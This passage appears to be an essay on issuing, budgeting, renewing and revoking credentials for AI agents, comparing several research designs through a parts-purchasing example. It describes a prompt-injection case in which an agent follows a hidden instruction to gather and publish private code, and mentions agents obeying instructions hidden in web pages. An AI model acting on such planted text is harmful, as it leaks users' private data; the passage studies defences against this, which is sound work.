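In the second case, an agent reads a hidden instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private repository after another, and the price rises until it can't afford a ninth. The issuer refuses to let the agent publish anything, because the agent has already handled both untrusted text and private code.

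In the second case, forbidding the combination mattered more than the budget, which only limited how much private code the agent could open and for how long. As Parkinson and colleagues point out, an agent can leak data in seconds, so capping its authority over time does not limit the harm.

Earlier budget schemes relied on human employees to save their allowance out of self-interest, since those who used it up fastest were more likely to be audited. An agent "has no fear of audit", so Parkinson and colleagues make the issuer enforce the budget whatever the agent does. They also show the agent prices, hoping it will choose cheaper permissions, and they name this as the first thing to test.

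This arrangement is a weak form of probation. The issuer checks what the agent holds and how often it asks for more, but not whether it used its permissions honestly. A purchasing agent that orders parts at its usual pace and never pays would look normal. Running out is also a mild penalty. In the example, an empty budget refills in two hours, whereas the parts agent's operator stands to lose 990 in future fees if the association refuses it for good.

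### Authority that follows the evidence

Shajari's design comes closer to conditional renewal because an agent has authority only to the extent that current evidence supports it, up to a ceiling that its principal sets. The design distinguishes evidence that is no longer valid from evidence that is still valid but no longer applies. For example, a good test result for last month's model is still a true record, but it is weak evidence about this month's model.

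Shajari built a prototype around a trading agent with a simulated broker. In one test, the agent was allowed to trade on its own based on evidence from normal market conditions, and the market then moved into unfamiliar ones. Although the agent hadn't changed or done anything wrong, the software cut its maximum order from $10,000 to $1,000 and limited it to proposing trades for a person to approve. When normal conditions returned, the software restored the agent's authority.

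In another test, two sets of rules were applied to the same evidence about an agent. The cautious rules cut the order limit to $1,000 and ended live trading. The more tolerant rules allowed live trading to continue with a limit of $5,000. An operator could therefore keep one issuer's credential and lose another's on the same record.

The prototype also handled orders that were still pending when the agent's authority changed. Each change in authority got a new number, and each order carried the number in force when the software approved it. After a cut, the software rejected an order with the old number before it reached the broker. The parts agent's suppliers could use the same method, but only for orders that haven't shipped. If the association cuts the agent's limit while an order waits in the warehouse, the supplier would find that the numbers differ and ask for fresh approval before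 shipping.

Shajari also describes how the system should respond when monitoring finds bad behaviour. If an agent starts following instructions hidden in web pages, for example, the system would stop it from trading on its own and let it propose only small orders. But Shajari did not test this response or build a detector to trigger it. The tests supplied each change directly to the software, so they show that it reacted as intended, but not whether, or how quickly, it would detect misconduct. Shajari wrote both the software and the tests, and has patent applications pending on the subject.

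### An issuer that strangers would trust

These designs mostly protect people from agents that work for them. Parkinson and colleagues assume that the agent's owner is benign, and in Zhang and Zhang the user who benefits from the agent's work also sets the ceiling on its authority. A bicycle parts supplier dealing with someone else's agent also needs protection from the agent's owner, so it needs an issuer that the owner doesn't control.

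Web certificates work because a few browser makers decide which issuers to trust and nearly every website accepts their decisions. Agents have no widely trusted issuer yet. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites surveys that describe agent communication protocols as immature in security, identity and interoperability. A trade association might act as the trusted issuer for its own members, but an agent that buys from four industries might then need four credentials, each with its own review and possibly its own bond.

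An outside issuer, such as an association, also sees less of what an agent does. A firm that runs its own issuer can log each action within seconds, while an association may wait two weeks for a complaint. The firm could share its log, but the association would then be relying on evidence produced by the operator, which may intend to cheat.

### Long jobs and short leases

Short leases can interrupt honest work. In the example by Parkinson and colleagues, an agent that needs to read and write to one public code repository uses at least 12 units of its budget a minute and regains five, so a full budget of 600 lasts less than an hour and a half. An honest agent on a three-hour repair would have to stop and ask its owner for more, possibly with half the files changed.

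Owners can get tired of such requests. One company reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, which Parkinson and colleagues cite as evidence that people tend to approve whatever lets the work continue. Their issuer combines pending requests into a single question. In the simulated attack, the agent was supposed to be summarizing reported problems, and the owner saw one request for access to 22 private code repositories. That is much harder to approve without thinking.

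Another solution is a closing lease, which lets an agent finish what it has started but begin nothing new. After a refusal, the parts agent should still be able to receive goods and pay its invoices. If the association cut off its payments too, the refusal would create unpaid invoices and harm the suppliers it was meant to protect. A closing lease leaves an agent under suspicion with some access, so it should cover only the invoices and deliveries already on record.

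### Who supplies the evidence

Suppliers are the obvious witnesses to the parts agent's conduct, but they have their own interests. A supplier that has lost the bicycle chain's business might complain out of spite, and a genuine complaint might concern an invoice that the operator was right to dispute. The association could ask a payment company to confirm whether the money arrived, which would reveal a missed payment on the day it fell due, without anyone having to complain. The operator would have to let the association see its payments, which would also show how much it buys and from whom.

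Payment records can't show that an agent has copied a supplier's price list. An audit might, but one costing 500 a year would take about 14% of the operator's fees. Audits therefore make more sense for operators that want high limits, and newcomers can start with low limits.

The evidence also has to be pooled across all of an operator's agents. In the budget design, an agent and any helpers it creates share one budget, so it can't get a new budget by starting a copy of itself. An association could similarly keep one record per operator. A fault in one of an honest firm's agents would then reduce the limits of all the others.

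### How far back the review looks

A review must look back far enough to include the evidence that takes longest to appear, but the association must also decide how long an old complaint should count. A firm that paid late twice in its first year is still penalized in its tenth if complaints count forever, but an operator can misbehave, wait and misbehave again if they lose weight quickly.

The surcharge in the budget design counts each past request for half as much after a fixed interval, which suggests a compromise. Suppose a complaint about late payment loses half its weight every 30 days. Two complaints in the same week would count as nearly two, while two complaints three months apart would count as little more than one. The association should measure the 30 days from when it receives the complaint, since a complaint that takes 30 days to arrive would otherwise lose half its weight before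 anybody read it. Proven theft should keep its full weight permanently, because otherwise an operator could steal, wait for the record to fade, and steal again.

When an operator changes models, its record of paying debts is still relevant, but evidence about how accurately the old model placed orders may no longer apply. The association could keep one record for the firm and another for each version of its software. If a new version had to spend its first fortnight on a lower credit limit, an operator that updated every month would spend nearly half its time on that limit, so it might put off useful updates, including security fixes.

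Shajari suggests holding a new version back until the system has determined what authority that version should have. The parts agent's operator could run the new version on prepaid orders while the old one kept its credit limit. The operator would pay for two systems for two weeks, which is probably cheaper than losing credit every month.

### Refusals and outages

If a credential expires and no new one arrives, a supplier can't tell whether the association has refused the agent or its server has failed, so the association should sign refusals as well as renewals. In Parkinson and colleagues' design, the issuer states the cause of each refusal and any cheaper alternative. An association could give the operator the full reason and tell suppliers only that the agent has lost its credit, which would limit the damage to an innocent firm's reputation.

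Suppliers also need a rule for when a check on an agent's authority gets no answer. In Shajari's design, a checkpoint that can't confirm an agent's current authority within a set time must block the action or obtain a complete new approval. This is safe but penalises honest operators for a failure they didn't cause. For the parts agent, suppliers could stop giving credit during an outage but keep accepting prepaid orders. Paying for a 300 order two weeks early costs about 1 at an interest rate of 10% a year. That is trivial for a firm with cash, but a firm without it would have to stop ordering.

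The rule also removes most of the gain from knocking out the association's server, since an operator that expects a refusal still can't get goods on credit. Someone who only wants to disrupt trade could still do so by attacking the server. Attackers can cause similar trouble without touching the server, by draining an agent's budget or planting evidence that makes its behaviour look suspicious. An issuer that reacts strongly to weak evidence makes such attacks easier.

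### Shrinking authority or ending it

An association could refuse the parts agent outright, lower its credit limit, allow only prepaid orders or require a person to approve each purchase. Shajari prefers separate limits like these to a single trust score, because an agent can be good at one task and unreliable at another. A mistaken limit also does less harm than a mistaken permanent refusal. If the limit halves an honest operator's income for 60 days, it costs the operator about 225, compared with 990 for the refusal.

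The smaller penalty also deters less. With an 80% chance of detection, the expected loss from a theft falls to about 180, so a reduction wouldn't deter a theft of 300. An association could use reductions for late payments and unclear complaints, and keep permanent refusal for proven theft.

Zhang and Zhang allow an agent's authority to shrink without evidence, because a reduction can't take the agent over its ceiling. That makes sense for a user who controls their own agent. But an outside issuer that could cut limits without giving a reason would have a lot of power over the firms that depend on it, and honest operators might stay away.

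Shajari suggests that issuers could take authority away faster than they return it, and could build in a delay so that an agent doesn't swing between two levels. An association might cut a limit the day it learns of a missing payment, then restore it in steps over two months. This protects suppliers while the facts are unclear. But if the operator successfully challenges the cut after three days, the association should restore the old limit at once.

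### Appeals

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that people should be able to trace an agent's actions to a person, limit them to what that person delegated, and contest them afterwards. Few documented deployments reliably allow all three. Operators also need the right to contest decisions about renewing an agent's credentials.

The agent's software could handle simple appeals. If the association refuses renewal over an unpaid invoice, the software can send the bank's confirmation of payment and get a decision within minutes. For anything that needs judgement, a person at the firm should make the appeal, and somebody who had no part in the refusal should hear it. Parkinson and colleagues recommend that an issuer explain an agent's requests to its owner using facts the issuer holds, because the agent's own account could be the product of a hostile instruction. The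 same caution applies to an agent's explanation of why it failed a review.

An honest operator that depends entirely on credit loses 70 in fees over a week if its credit stays frozen during an appeal. A fee of 100 for each appeal would discourage hopeless ones but raise the honest operator's cost to 170. The association could refund the fee and pay the lost 70 when an appeal succeeds. Paying for its own mistakes would give it a reason to check the evidence before refusing. But it would also have a reason to reject valid appeals, so somebody outside the association should decide the expensive ones.
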